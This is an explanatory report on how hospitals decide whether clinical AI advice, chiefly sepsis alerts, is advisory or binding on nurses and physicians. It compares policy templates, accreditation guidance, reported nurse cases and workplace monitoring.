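# Advisory or binding: hospital policy on clinical AI recommendations and the accountability of clinicians

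## What separates advisory from binding AI advice?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a patient. Hospitals have long used simple forms of it, such as drug-allergy warnings, and many now run AI models that estimate a patient's risk from the medical record. A hospital that installs such a model must decide whether to treat its output as advice, ask staff for a reason when they depart from it, or make it binding. The choice matters most when a clinician thinks the software is wrong.

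In an invented case, a 70-kilogram man with chronic heart failure comes into hospital at night with a severe asthma attack. The emergency team gives him steroids and repeated doses of albuterol, an inhaled drug that opens the airways, and sends him to a ward. At four in the morning his heart rate, breathing rate, white cell count and lactate are all high. Lactate often builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The hospital's sepsis model combines these numbers into a risk score, which crosses a threshold and triggers a flag on the nurse's screen.

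The nurse doubts it. Albuterol speeds up the heart and can raise lactate, steroids raise the white cell count, and the asthma explains the breathing. The man has no fever, his blood pressure is normal, and he says he feels better than he did at midnight. She is right, but she cannot be sure at four in the morning, because a chest infection can set off an asthma attack and steroids can hide a fever.

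### Sepsis and its protocols

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, its most severe form, blood pressure falls dangerously low. The international guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) class both as emergencies. They recommend taking blood cultures (blood samples tested for bacteria), ideally before the first antibiotic, and suggest measuring lactate. Where sepsis has reduced the blood supply to the tissues, they suggest at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours. Antibiotics should start within an hour if the patient is in shock or probably has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they should start within three hours if the concern persists after a rapid work-up.

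The fluid for the man with asthma comes to 2.1 litres. A weak heart may not cope with that much, and the excess can back up into his lungs.

The guidelines allow for a patient like him. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign asks clinicians to quickly weigh noninfectious causes, adjust the fluid volume to the patient, and consider holding back antibiotics when infection is unlikely and there is no shock. Its panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for the antibiotic deadlines. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit in Minnesota, told CHEST Physician that the new edition had "backed off a bit" from the one-hour instruction.

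A hospital protocol is usually less flexible than a guideline. It is a fixed sequence of steps that staff begin when a condition is met, and that condition can be the software's flag. Hospitals have reasons to write one for sepsis, since the guidelines recommend standard procedures for treating it, though on very low-certainty evidence, and Medicare, the US federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, measures hospitals on a sepsis "bundle". *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* lists the parts of that bundle as cultures, lactate, fluids and broad-spectrum antibiotics, each with a time limit. If the protocol omits the guideline's exceptions, the flag starts a treatment that the guideline would have let a clinician postpone. The duty to act on the flag comes from the hospital, since the software produces only a score.

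### What a nurse may do, and what a physician may do

Physicians diagnose and prescribe. Registered nurses assess patients, give the treatment that others have ordered and watch for trouble. In most places they cannot order antibiotics or two litres of fluid on their own, though nurse practitioners, who have further training, often can. If the hospital's physicians approve a protocol in advance as a standing order, nurses may start the treatment without waiting for anyone, and starting it also becomes their task.

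A nurse keeps the professional duty to question an order she believes is unsafe and to take her concern to the charge nurse, who runs the shift, or to a physician. She can decline the order, delay it and call someone, but she cannot substitute a different treatment. Her ability to override the system, meaning to act against its output, is therefore more limited than a physician's.

### Six levels

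The table ranks the rules that a hospital might write for the flag, starting from the loosest.

| Level | What the nurse may do | Who decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Output shown on request | Leave the score unopened, or read it and move on | The nurse | At most, a log entry showing that she opened it |
| 2. Alert that she can dismiss | Close it and carry on | The nurse | The times of the alert and the dismissal |
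| 3. Alert that she must acknowledge | Confirm that she has seen it, then use her judgment | The nurse | Her name and the time, without a reason |
| 4. Override with a recorded reason | Decline the protocol once she has entered a reason | The nurse, who must explain herself | The flag, her reason, her name and the time |
| 5. Override only with a physician's approval | Ask a physician to release her from the protocol | The physician | Her request and the physician's answer, under both names |
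| 6. Automatic action | Try to stop orders that have already gone out | The hospital, in advance, unless a clinician steps in | The automatic orders and any cancellation |

At levels 1 to 3 the recommendation is advisory, since the nurse can depart from it without permission or justification. Level 4 is a comply-or-explain rule. Levels 5 and 6 are binding, though level 6 has a qualification discussed below.

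A single product can operate at more than one level. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a design that shows lesser findings only when the clinician opens a dashboard and sends an active alert for serious ones. An alert that interrupts clinicians does not by itself oblige them to act on it. The kidney-transplant system in *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* interrupted physicians with pop-ups, but it was still level 2 because they could leave the pop-ups unanswered and continue with the prescription they had planned.

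If the nurse had been wrong and the man did have sepsis, the level 3 log would show that she saw the warning but not why she set it aside. Her reason would be on record only if she had also written a note in the chart. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes a fuller record, in which staff mark each alert as acknowledged, assessed, escalated, resolved or deferred with a rationale. The nurse could then enter "deferred: albuterol and steroids, no fever, repeat lactate at six". If the hospital requires that entry, it has moved to level 4, where she must give a reason but nobody has to approve it.

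Level 5 introduces the hard stop, a screen that blocks an order until a condition is met. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for both outright blocks and blocks that a third party can lift, and describes such alerts as increasingly common but sometimes problematic. The third party is often a pharmacist or a specialist, according to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*.

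Most hard stops block something that a clinician wants to do, such as ordering a dangerous pair of drugs. A sepsis protocol requires something that the nurse wants to leave undone, so the hospital has to keep the task open until a physician releases her from it. Policies can easily leave out whether she should start the fluid or wait if the physician on call is busy with another emergency for forty minutes, and this largely determines how strongly the protocol binds her. If she has to start, she is bound during the period when the fluid could do its harm. A rule that lets her wait is considerably less binding, though both versions sit at level 5.

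At level 6 the software sends out the orders itself. It can order blood tests from the laboratory and antibiotics from the pharmacy. On an ordinary ward, though, a person still has to hang the bag of fluid, and that person may well be the same nurse. If she can cancel everything with one click and without anyone's consent, she has more freedom than at level 5. But the default has changed, because the orders now stand if nobody does anything.

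The level also depends on the clinician's role. A policy that lets "the treating clinician" override a recommendation with a reason is level 4 for a physician, but level 5 for a nurse if the hospital reads those words as excluding nurses.

### Labels that mislead

The usual terms are a poor guide to what staff may do. A soft stop is broadly an alert that the user can get past, but writers disagree about what the user must do first. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, the physician must give a reason. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, an acknowledgement is usually enough, and in *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, prescribers can close the alert without making any decision. A hospital that announces "a soft stop for sepsis" could therefore mean level 2, 3 or 4.

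Software classifications also cause confusion, because they grade what the machine does but people read them as grading what staff must do. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies AI for the codes US clinicians use to bill for their services. It divides AI into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and splits the autonomous class into three grades. In the lowest, a clinician accepts or rejects the recommendation. In the middle grade, the clinician gets a reasonable chance to stop the action before it begins, and in the highest, the action continues unless someone intervenes. The highest grade resembles level 6, but the lowest describes a highly capable program whose advice a physician may refuse outright. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also separates capability from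 authority, since a very capable system can hold little authority if a clinician must approve each step. Conversely, a crude score becomes binding as soon as a hospital ties a compulsory protocol to it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses related words to decide which software counts as a medical device. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) exempts some programs that inform health professionals, including nurses, without being meant to "replace or direct" their judgment. A sepsis alarm is not exempt because, in the agency's reading, it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports a decision too urgent for the user to check the basis of the advice. This determines whether the FDA oversees the alarm as a device, but it does not oblige a nurse to obey it.

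### Using, looking and acting

When a hospital makes an AI tool "mandatory", it may be imposing any of three duties.

A duty to use the tool means staff must run it. In the asthma case, the nurse must record the man's vital signs on schedule so the model has the data it needs. A duty to look means she must read the flag and take it seriously, perhaps by going back to the bedside within fifteen minutes. A duty to act means she must start the protocol.

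A hospital can impose the duties to use and to look, and punish breaches of them, while leaving treatment entirely to the clinician's judgment. Under such a policy, a nurse breaks a rule if she never opens the flag, but she complies fully if she opens it, re-examines the man and decides against fluids. The six-level scale mostly measures the duty to act, although level 3 also enforces a weak version of the duty to look. It is weak because a click doesn't prove that the nurse looked.

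Clinicians can confuse a duty to use an AI tool with a duty to follow its advice. In *Are physicians ready for precision antibiotic prescribing?*, Huang, George and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 physicians at a hospital in India and 15 at one in Singapore about a possible AI tool for choosing antibiotics, including whether its use should be voluntary or mandatory. The question didn't imply that physicians would have to prescribe what the tool recommended, yet a senior consultant answered that compulsion makes people feel they "will lose your freedom". Some of that worry is justified, because a physician who has already chosen a drug must still spend time and effort working through the system. But losing that time is less serious than losing the decision, and a hospital that writes only "mandatory" invites its staff to assume that they must also follow the tool's recommendations.

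A hospital can also divide the duty to act, making some steps of the protocol more binding than others. The protocol includes a blood draw, which would do the man little harm, and 2.1 litres of fluid, which could put him in intensive care.

### The written rule and the pressure staff feel

Suppose the hospital's policy describes the flag as support for clinical judgment and the nurse can dismiss it with a click, which makes it level 2 on paper. But managers also circulate a monthly list of patients whose antibiotics came late, naming the nurse responsible for each, and the charge nurse asks about every open flag on her round. Most nurses would start the protocol. This is de facto compulsion, which means pressure to follow an officially optional output, whether from protocols, targets, monitoring or fear of discipline. The Nurse.org article *AI Told a Nurse to Load a Dialysis Patient with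 Fluids* reports a similar case at a Nevada hospital, where a charge nurse pressed a colleague to follow an AI-driven sepsis protocol that the colleague thought dangerous, while the hospital maintained that its AI tools only support clinicians.

A rule can also be less binding in practice than on paper. A level 4 rule that requires a reason but accepts a typed full stop works like level 2, and staff soon learn this.

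Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, can lead clinicians to follow AI advice even without pressure from a manager. The FDA warns that this bias grows in urgent situations because the user has no time to consider other information. A tired nurse with six patients may follow a flag even when completely free to dismiss it, so a permissive rule does not prove that anyone exercised judgment.

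### Who answers for the result

The man could be harmed whatever the nurse decides. The fluid might flood his lungs, or, if she is wrong about the cause, an untreated infection might kill him. He or his family could then sue for negligence, the law that makes people pay for injuries caused by their carelessness. Broadly, a patient has to show that the clinician owed him care, fell below the standard of care, and injured him by doing so. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably careful clinician in the circumstances. Legal systems differ on how much an AI output or a hospital protocol counts in setting that standard.

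The hospital may have to pay even if it wasn't careless itself. Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for its employees' negligence at work. Ward nurses are usually employees, but many American physicians are independent contractors, so a hospital is less automatically responsible for them.

Accountability is wider than liability. It means having to explain a decision and bear its consequences, whether before a court, a licensing board, an employer or the patient. A nurse can lose her job over a flag that never leads to a court case. In ordinary medicine, the person who decides is roughly the person held accountable. A junior doctor in Singapore told Huang and colleagues that juniors follow a senior who rejects the software's recommendation, because juniors neither make the final decision nor carry most of the legal responsibility. Binding AI rules can separate the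 decision from the accountability. At levels 5 and 6, a hospital committee has made most of the decision months earlier, and the nurse carries it out under her own licence.

### Three answers

The oldest answer is to leave the decision with the clinician. The nurse knows what the man inhaled an hour ago and has heard him say he feels better, and the model may have neither fact. Flags are also often wrong. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in which only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. That result is old and is weak evidence about the best current models, but it explains much of the distrust on the wards.

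Others would require compliance wherever the AI has proved better than unaided judgment, arguing that clinicians dismiss good warnings as well as bad ones. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 19,580 emergency patients in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This association does not show that requiring clinicians to follow alerts saves lives, but if acting promptly on a good alert helps patients, mistakenly dismissing one can harm them.

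A third camp wants the rule to vary with the risk. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* calls for explicit limits on how much a system may do alone and rules on when a case must be referred to a human. Members of the public in *Cautious optimism* similarly accepted less supervision where the stakes are low. For the man with asthma, such a rule might require the nurse to repeat the lactate, draw cultures and get a physician to the bedside within half an hour, but leave decisions about fluid and antibiotics to the nurse and physician.

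## How do hospitals write their rules on AI advice?

A nurse's instructions about a sepsis flag usually come from at least two documents. The hospital's AI policy covers all its AI tools and contains the language about human judgment. A separate protocol for the sepsis tool sets out what staff do when a flag appears. The policy is easier to find and quote, but the protocol usually determines how binding the advice is.

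Few hospitals have to write their AI policy from scratch. The American Medical Association has a model policy that they can download and adapt, according to its *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization’s needs*. The Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonpartisan research organisation, published a fill-in template in August 2026. Hospitals using *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) tick boxes and name the officers responsible, and KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) explains the choices. Two policies already in force differ from the KHI template in useful ways. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) covers a group of New York hospitals, and the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* (2026) also applies to its clinical partner, Nebraska Medicine.

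### Who approves the tool

At a hospital that has adopted the Kansas template, a department that wants a sepsis model submits a written request describing the model's purpose, the data it needs, its proposed risk level and the evidence that it works. The request then needs four written approvals: clinical, IT security, compliance, and that of a final authority such as the chief executive. Sometimes nobody makes a request, because the model came bundled with the electronic record system. KHI warns that such a model is still an AI tool and needs a risk level and an entry in the hospital's register.

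The template leaves the drafting to a compliance officer, an IT director or the chief medical officer. The chief nursing officer reviews the parts on clinical documentation and alert fatigue (staff tending to stop noticing alerts when there are too many). The approval page has signature lines for the chief executive, the chief medical officer, compliance, IT and the board chair, but not for the chief nursing officer, and the template has no place for a ward nurse. KHI estimates that one reviewer can complete the module containing the override rule in 20 to 30 minutes, not counting meetings and legal review.

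At Mount Sinai, an AI Review Board must approve any tool used in patient care. Nebraska's AI governance groups only advise and coordinate, while the existing clinical committees keep authority over patient safety and clinical decisions. Nebraska guarantees clinicians a standing place in those groups but does not require any of them to be nurses. Technology departments own both policies, and Nebraska's chief information security officer and vice president for IT signed its policy. That may be why both policies cover data security in detail but hardly discuss what happens when a nurse disagrees with an AI tool's flag.

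### What the risk level settles

KHI sorts uses of AI into three tiers. Checking the grammar of an internal memo is Tier C, scheduling staff is Tier B, and anything that affects diagnosis or treatment, such as a sepsis model, is Tier A. Before staff use a Tier A tool, the hospital must validate the tool, train the staff and authorise them in writing. A licensed clinician must also review every output.

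The tier determines how carefully the hospital checks the tool and prepares its users, not whether a nurse must act on its flag. A score she can leave unopened is Tier A, and so is a flag that requires her to give 2.1 litres of fluid. KHI tells hospitals to move a tool to a higher tier if its use becomes more automated, but a sepsis model is already in the top tier, so making its use compulsory doesn't change its classification. The template does restrict automatic action (level 6) by barring AI from issuing treatment orders without an attending physician's review unless the hospital specifically approves it.

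Mount Sinai Health System instead sorts tools by purpose: patient care, research, employment, education and everything else. Approval for one use does not carry over to another, and a tool should go back for evaluation if its intended use changes materially. Making an optional flag compulsory seems to be a material change, although the policy doesn't give that example. Mount Sinai's rule is therefore more likely than a risk tier to trigger a review when advice becomes binding.

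### The wording on override

The Kansas template has the most explicit wording. In its module on predictive alerts, a checkbox option lets clinicians override any alert or recommendation "without penalty and without requiring documentation of the reason". This is level 2 on the six-level scale, or level 3 if the nurse must acknowledge the alert. It rules out level 4 as well as level 5, because requiring a reason would breach it. The option is not compulsory, but KHI advises most hospitals to select it. The template never defines "clinician". The word presumably includes nurses, since the module covers alerts sent to them, but a careful hospital would add "including registered nurses".

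At Mount Sinai Health System, AI users "must have the ability to override any decisions made by AI Tools". AI users include all employees who interact with a tool, so the nurse counts. But the ability to override doesn't protect her from consequences afterwards. Her manager could demand a written reason, count her overrides and question her about them the next morning without breaking this rule. Even level 6 fits the wording if she can cancel the orders. Level 5 is doubtful, because she could only ask a physician to release her.

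Under the University of Nebraska Medical Center's rules, AI may not make the final decision in place of a clinician. Staff must review its output before acting and may not base a decision on it alone. These rules restrain a nurse who wants to follow an AI recommendation, but they include no override clause, so they do not expressly protect a nurse who wants to reject one.

These rules also allow a binding protocol. If a committee of physicians decides that every flagged patient gets fluid, the committee has made the decision and the AI has not replaced anyone. If the protocol also requires a blood pressure reading, the AI output is no longer its sole basis. A hospital can therefore require the nurse to act on the flag and still truthfully say that AI never makes the final decision.

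| Policy | Clinical judgment | Override | Reason for departing | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KHI template | AI does not replace it; a risk score is one input among several | Allowed without penalty, if the hospital ticks the box | Not required, if the hospital ticks the same box | From counselling to dismissal, as the hospital chooses |
| Mount Sinai Health System | Human oversight is always present | Users must be able to override | No clause | Up to immediate dismissal for violating the policy |
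| University of Nebraska Medical Center | A qualified human makes the final decision | No clause | No clause | Under the institution's HR policy |

A policy's definition of AI can limit which tools these clauses cover. Nebraska excludes rule-based systems that do not learn, infer or reason with probabilities. A sepsis alarm that fires when a few vital signs cross fixed limits therefore falls outside the policy, even if it triggers the same protocol as an AI alarm. Mount Sinai defines an AI tool as one that can "independently change its own analytical methods". Read literally, that excludes a model whose formula stays fixed after training, although the same policy lists risk prediction models as an example of AI. The nurse cannot tell from a flag which kind of software produced it, and her duties are the same either way.

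### Records, reviews and discipline

A nurse saves time if she can dismiss an alert without giving a reason, but she may later need a record of why she did it. Under the Kansas template, staff must immediately file an incident report if failure to act on an alert contributed to harm. The log of a dismissed alert doesn't include a reason, so she would benefit from writing a short note in the chart even where the policy doesn't require one.

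KHI also supplies a sample statement for the patient's chart. It records that AI supported a task such as sepsis flagging, that the attending physician decided "independently" after a full assessment, and that the AI output was one input among several. This wording suits a physician who did all of that, but not the nurse, who closed the flag before any physician had seen the man. Because the claim of independence is written in advance, it is also poor evidence that anyone exercised judgment. The companion guide has a more neutral version, in which "the responsible licensed clinician" made the final decision.

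In the Kansas template, the chief medical officer reviews overrides afterwards. KHI explains that if a large proportion of clinicians override the same alert, its threshold may need adjusting. Without recorded reasons, however, the officer cannot easily tell whether clinicians overrode an alert because its threshold was badly set or because they were exhausted on a night shift. The officer also approves changes to the threshold, which makes a bad alert easy to fix but means that he or she reviews the results of settings he or she approved.

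Mount Sinai requires reviews of patient-care tools at least quarterly for their first two years and at least yearly after that. The reviews cover the tools' performance, but the policy doesn't mention overrides. A committee could therefore learn that a model's accuracy had fallen, but not that nurses had stopped trusting it a year earlier.

Only the Kansas template expressly protects staff from discipline for overriding AI. The rules in all three documents are more obviously aimed at staff who trust AI too much than at those who override it. Mount Sinai expects users to "carefully review models, inputs, and outputs for errors", though a ward nurse has no means of reviewing a model. Mount Sinai also bars the use of AI tools to monitor or discipline employees without written consent from its AI Executive Committee. The clause seems aimed at personnel software, but a nurse disciplined because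 of a list of AI flags she ignored could argue that it covers her.

### What the accreditor asks

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* recommends that hospitals have a written policy, a governance structure with suitable technical expertise, and regular reports to the board. It also recommends that they protect patient data, assess bias, train staff, monitor tools after installation, and report safety events confidentially to an independent body. Tools that "inform or drive clinical decisions" need checking more often than administrative ones.

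The guidance warns that overreliance on AI could diminish human judgment, and supports keeping people in the decision-making process. But it doesn't advise hospitals to state who may override a recommendation, whether they must explain why, or whether they can be punished for it, so a hospital could follow all seven elements of the guidance and operate at any level of the scale.

The guidance is not compulsory either. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, a January 2026 commentary in the journal JAMA, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen point out that the Joint Commission had not made it a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. They doubt that small hospitals could afford to follow it, and nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy on their own patients and 44%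 had tested it for bias. That research was published in January 2025, before the guidance existed, and it doesn't show how many hospitals have an AI policy or committee. A hospital could easily have both without having tested its AI.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary AI certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists its five areas as governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency with training. The certification covers the organisation, not any product. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The network tells patients that physicians and nurses stay "involved" in their care, which would be true at every level of the scale, including one where a nurse is required to give the fluid the AI recommends.

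### Bargaining for a rule

Unionised nurses can also negotiate rules on AI into their collective agreement. A hospital can normally change its own AI policy at any time, and Mount Sinai Health System reserves the right to do so. Management generally cannot change a collective agreement on its own while it is in force. A nurse who believes a manager has broken the agreement can file a grievance, which usually goes to an outside arbitrator if the two sides cannot settle it.

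Unions can bargain over matters that published policies mostly omit, such as notice before a hospital introduces a tool, seats for ward nurses on the committee, and limits on managers' use of alert logs. A clause barring discipline for good-faith overrides would give nurses roughly what the Kansas checkbox gives them, and an arbitrator could enforce it. A clause that only promises consultation is much weaker, because it leaves the nurse's authority at the bedside unchanged. Mount Sinai's policy includes a disclaimer that it does not restrict employees' rights under the National Labor Relations Act, the main US statute on private-sector unions.

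Physicians more often rely on the medical staff bylaws, the rules under which a hospital's physicians govern themselves. KHI tells hospitals that any penalty in the AI policy must be consistent with those bylaws, employment agreements and state employment law. Nurses without a union usually have neither bylaws nor a collective agreement to rely on, so they depend heavily on the wording of the AI policy.

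### Why hospitals want advice and protocols at once

One argument for advisory wording is patient safety. KHI's guide warns that inaccurate recommendations can harm patients when staff accept them without adequate review, and it treats overrides as a sign that an alert needs fixing. It also argues that policies that penalise override, even implicitly, "undermine clinical judgment and create liability". Courts may consider a hospital's own policy when they judge its conduct, so a policy that staff cannot follow is also a legal risk. CHCANYS's *Model Policy for the Use of AI Technology* (2026), written for community health centres in New York State, tells adopters to revise the text until they can comply with it.

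The third reason is staff acceptance. KHI notes that hospital staff commonly fear being replaced, and it expects that a written commitment to keep clinical roles will help win them over. That commitment concerns jobs, so a hospital could honour it fully and still give nurses no say over the flag.

The reasons for standard protocols come mostly from outside the AI policies, chiefly from the sepsis guidelines and Medicare's bundle. A protocol also gives an agency nurse on her first night the same steps as everyone else. Mount Sinai requires a documented protocol for each approved tool so that its use complies with the law and the institution's standards. KHI does not argue for compulsory treatment, but it accepts, in its rule on reporting harm from ignored alerts, that ignoring a correct alert can injure someone.

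A hospital persuaded by both sets of reasons can end up with documents that contradict each other. For each alert tool, KHI has hospitals name an "alert response owner", the clinical role responsible for acting on the alert, in an appendix that they can change without revising the policy. If a hospital names the bedside nurse, the main text gives the nurse the right to override the alert, but the appendix makes the nurse responsible for acting on it.

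The template also requires a hospital to follow the stricter rule when the template conflicts with a law or internal policy that the hospital has listed in it. Most of the examples concern privacy, security and accreditation, so KHI probably did not have treatment protocols in mind. But if a hospital lists its sepsis protocol, a manager could argue that the protocol is stricter and so takes precedence over the right to override. The hospital could prevent this by adding a sentence to the protocol that allows the nurse to withhold the fluid while she calls a physician.

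## How does optional advice become compulsory on the ward?

Two American nurses have each described a sepsis flag that they thought was wrong but found hard to set aside. In both cases, the hospital said that clinicians make the decisions. Journalists revealed both cases and got far more detail from the nurses than from the hospitals.

### A blood test in Sacramento

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, describes the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. By her account, an alert indicated that a patient had sepsis, but she was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not allowed for his leukaemia. As she understood the rules, nurses had to follow the protocol once the system flagged a patient, only a physician could approve an override, and she risked discipline if she overrode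 the alert and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test came back negative.

UC Davis, by contrast, told the Journal that it recommended steps such as taking blood after a sepsis alert but did not require them. It said a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgment and contact the physician. She would not face discipline for overriding an algorithm, it said, unless she did something "blatantly against standards of care".

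Beebe described level 5 on the six-level scale, while the hospital described something no stricter than level 4. Part of the disagreement may come from the instruction to contact the physician, which could mean either that the nurse reports a decision she has made herself or that she needs the physician's approval, as Beebe said. The exception for blatant departures is also vague, and a manager would probably interpret it after something had gone wrong.

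The negative test supports Beebe's judgment about this patient, but the hospital had good reason to want the test. Leukaemia distorts the white cell count, which can cause errors in a sepsis model, but it also weakens the immune system, so a real infection can kill quickly. A blood draw is a small intrusion compared with that risk. Beebe objected to more than the blood draw, telling the Journal that she felt "moral distress" when she knew the right thing to do and couldn't do it.

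### A refusal in Nevada

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026) gives the account of Adam Hart, the nurse in the Nevada dialysis case, which took place "a few years ago" at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson. He was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and a sepsis flag appeared. Following the protocol, the charge nurse told him to take her to a room immediately, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

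Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. The charge nurse and the physician have not given their accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists only one report of the event, with no exact date and no named developer for the sepsis model. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis or whether Hart faced any consequences for refusing. His belief that the fluid could have caused a life-threatening complication is plausible but can't be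 confirmed, because nobody gave her the fluid.

Hart got his way because a physician happened to be close enough to hear. On a ward at four in the morning, a nurse in his position might have had to hold out alone until someone called back.

### How a score becomes an order

The software's flag alerted the charge nurse, who followed the protocol and passed its instruction to Hart as an order. A nurse's doubt about a score is a clinical judgment, but it can look like insubordination once the score has become an order. Scientific American describes Hart's objection as landing "as defiance". The magazine adds that nobody acted in bad faith. The charge nurse may well have feared that a woman with very low blood pressure would die while the staff debated.

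An unexplained score is also difficult to challenge. Beebe said she could not know why the algorithm had flagged a patient for sepsis. If the flag had shown that the white cell count had raised the score, she could have pointed to the leukaemia. HIT Consultant reported that an American Nurses Association panel on AI, convened in April 2026, regarded opaque systems as incompatible with professional accountability because nurses must understand how a system produces its output.

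Rank also affects whether nurses feel able to ask questions before a tool arrives. In 2023 UC Davis introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs, on Beebe's unit. Beebe, a union representative, used the union's contract to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders. The nurses wanted to know how quickly they had to respond to the BioButton's alerts, and she says the leaders had few clear answers. A cautious nurse who gets no answer will probably assume she must respond at once. Beebe also felt managers saw nurses who asked such questions as resistant to technology. UC Davis dropped the device after piloting it for about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

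### Targets for treatment and targets for agreement

Medicare's sepsis measure, SEP-1, adds pressure indirectly, by giving hospital managers a financial reason to want every step done on time. It scores each case as all or nothing, so a hospital that gives antibiotics on time but takes the cultures late fails the case. Since fiscal year 2026, the results have counted towards a programme that adjusts what Medicare pays hospitals.

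However, the measure does not require hospitals to use AI or to obey it. Its clock starts when the patient's chart meets clinical criteria for severe sepsis or when a qualified practitioner, such as a physician, documents the condition, not when software flags the patient. Medicare also selects cases from patients whose final diagnosis codes include sepsis, so the man with asthma would normally not be counted. But at four in the morning nobody knows what his final diagnosis will be, and a hospital that wants a good score has reason to treat doubtful cases as sepsis.

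A hospital can also meet the measure with less than the standard 30 millilitres per kilogram if a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant orders a smaller volume and documents the reason. A note from a ward nurse is not enough. A hospital that builds its protocol around SEP-1 therefore has an incentive to make the nurse ask a physician for permission, which is level 5. Neither Beebe nor Hart mentioned the measure in the published accounts, so its role in their cases is unknown.

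This kind of pressure is older than AI. An article from the University of California, which runs UC Davis, describes a time when every emergency patient might go through the sepsis protocol, with its repeated checks and fluids. A clinician quoted there says an AI model now helps staff exclude patients who are not seriously at risk. If the model does this well, fewer patients get unnecessary treatment and nurses carry out the protocol less often, even if each remaining flag is harder to refuse.

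Health insurance offers an example of a target tied to the algorithm itself. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. The company said that the tool was a guide and that coverage decisions were based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan, not on the tool.

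Patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota that same month. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

If STAT's account is right, the company could call the prediction a guide while its managers treated departures from it as poor performance. SEP-1 differs because it rewards a hospital for treating sepsis promptly, whatever the software predicted. A hospital would come much closer to the naviHealth arrangement if it set a target for how often nurses start the protocol after an AI flag. Each false alarm that a nurse correctly dismissed would then count against the target.

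### Being watched

Nurses feel more pressure to meet a target when managers can trace each result to them. Kaiser Permanente, a large California health system, employs nurses who advise patients by telephone. In CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that colleagues who spent more than 15 minutes on a call routinely faced criticism or a performance meeting. They said call time counted towards monthly scores, and that Kaiser had also used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice.

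One nurse described a call with an elderly woman who had just received a terminal diagnosis. The nurse wanted to stay and comfort her but stopped herself, wondering whether she would "get disciplined for going off script". Kaiser denies using average call time to assess performance. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a union steward who has accompanied colleagues to these meetings, said she had not seen anyone fired for long calls. These nurses were responding to a time limit rather than to clinical advice from AI, but the case shows how monitoring can change care even when nobody orders the change.

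TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports a broader survey, in which the market research firm Black Book Research polled 202 nurses in August 2026. It found that 65% felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system, and 71% said their individual activities could be traced to them. About half (51%) said managers used AI-derived data in performance reviews or coaching, and 56% said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

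Only 38% of the nurses surveyed felt safe "overriding with AI", in TechTarget's words, which presumably means overriding the AI. The other 62% didn't necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have been unsure or had no occasion to override anything. The question also seems to have covered AI generally, including staffing and documentation tools, so it doesn't measure how nurses feel about sepsis flags.

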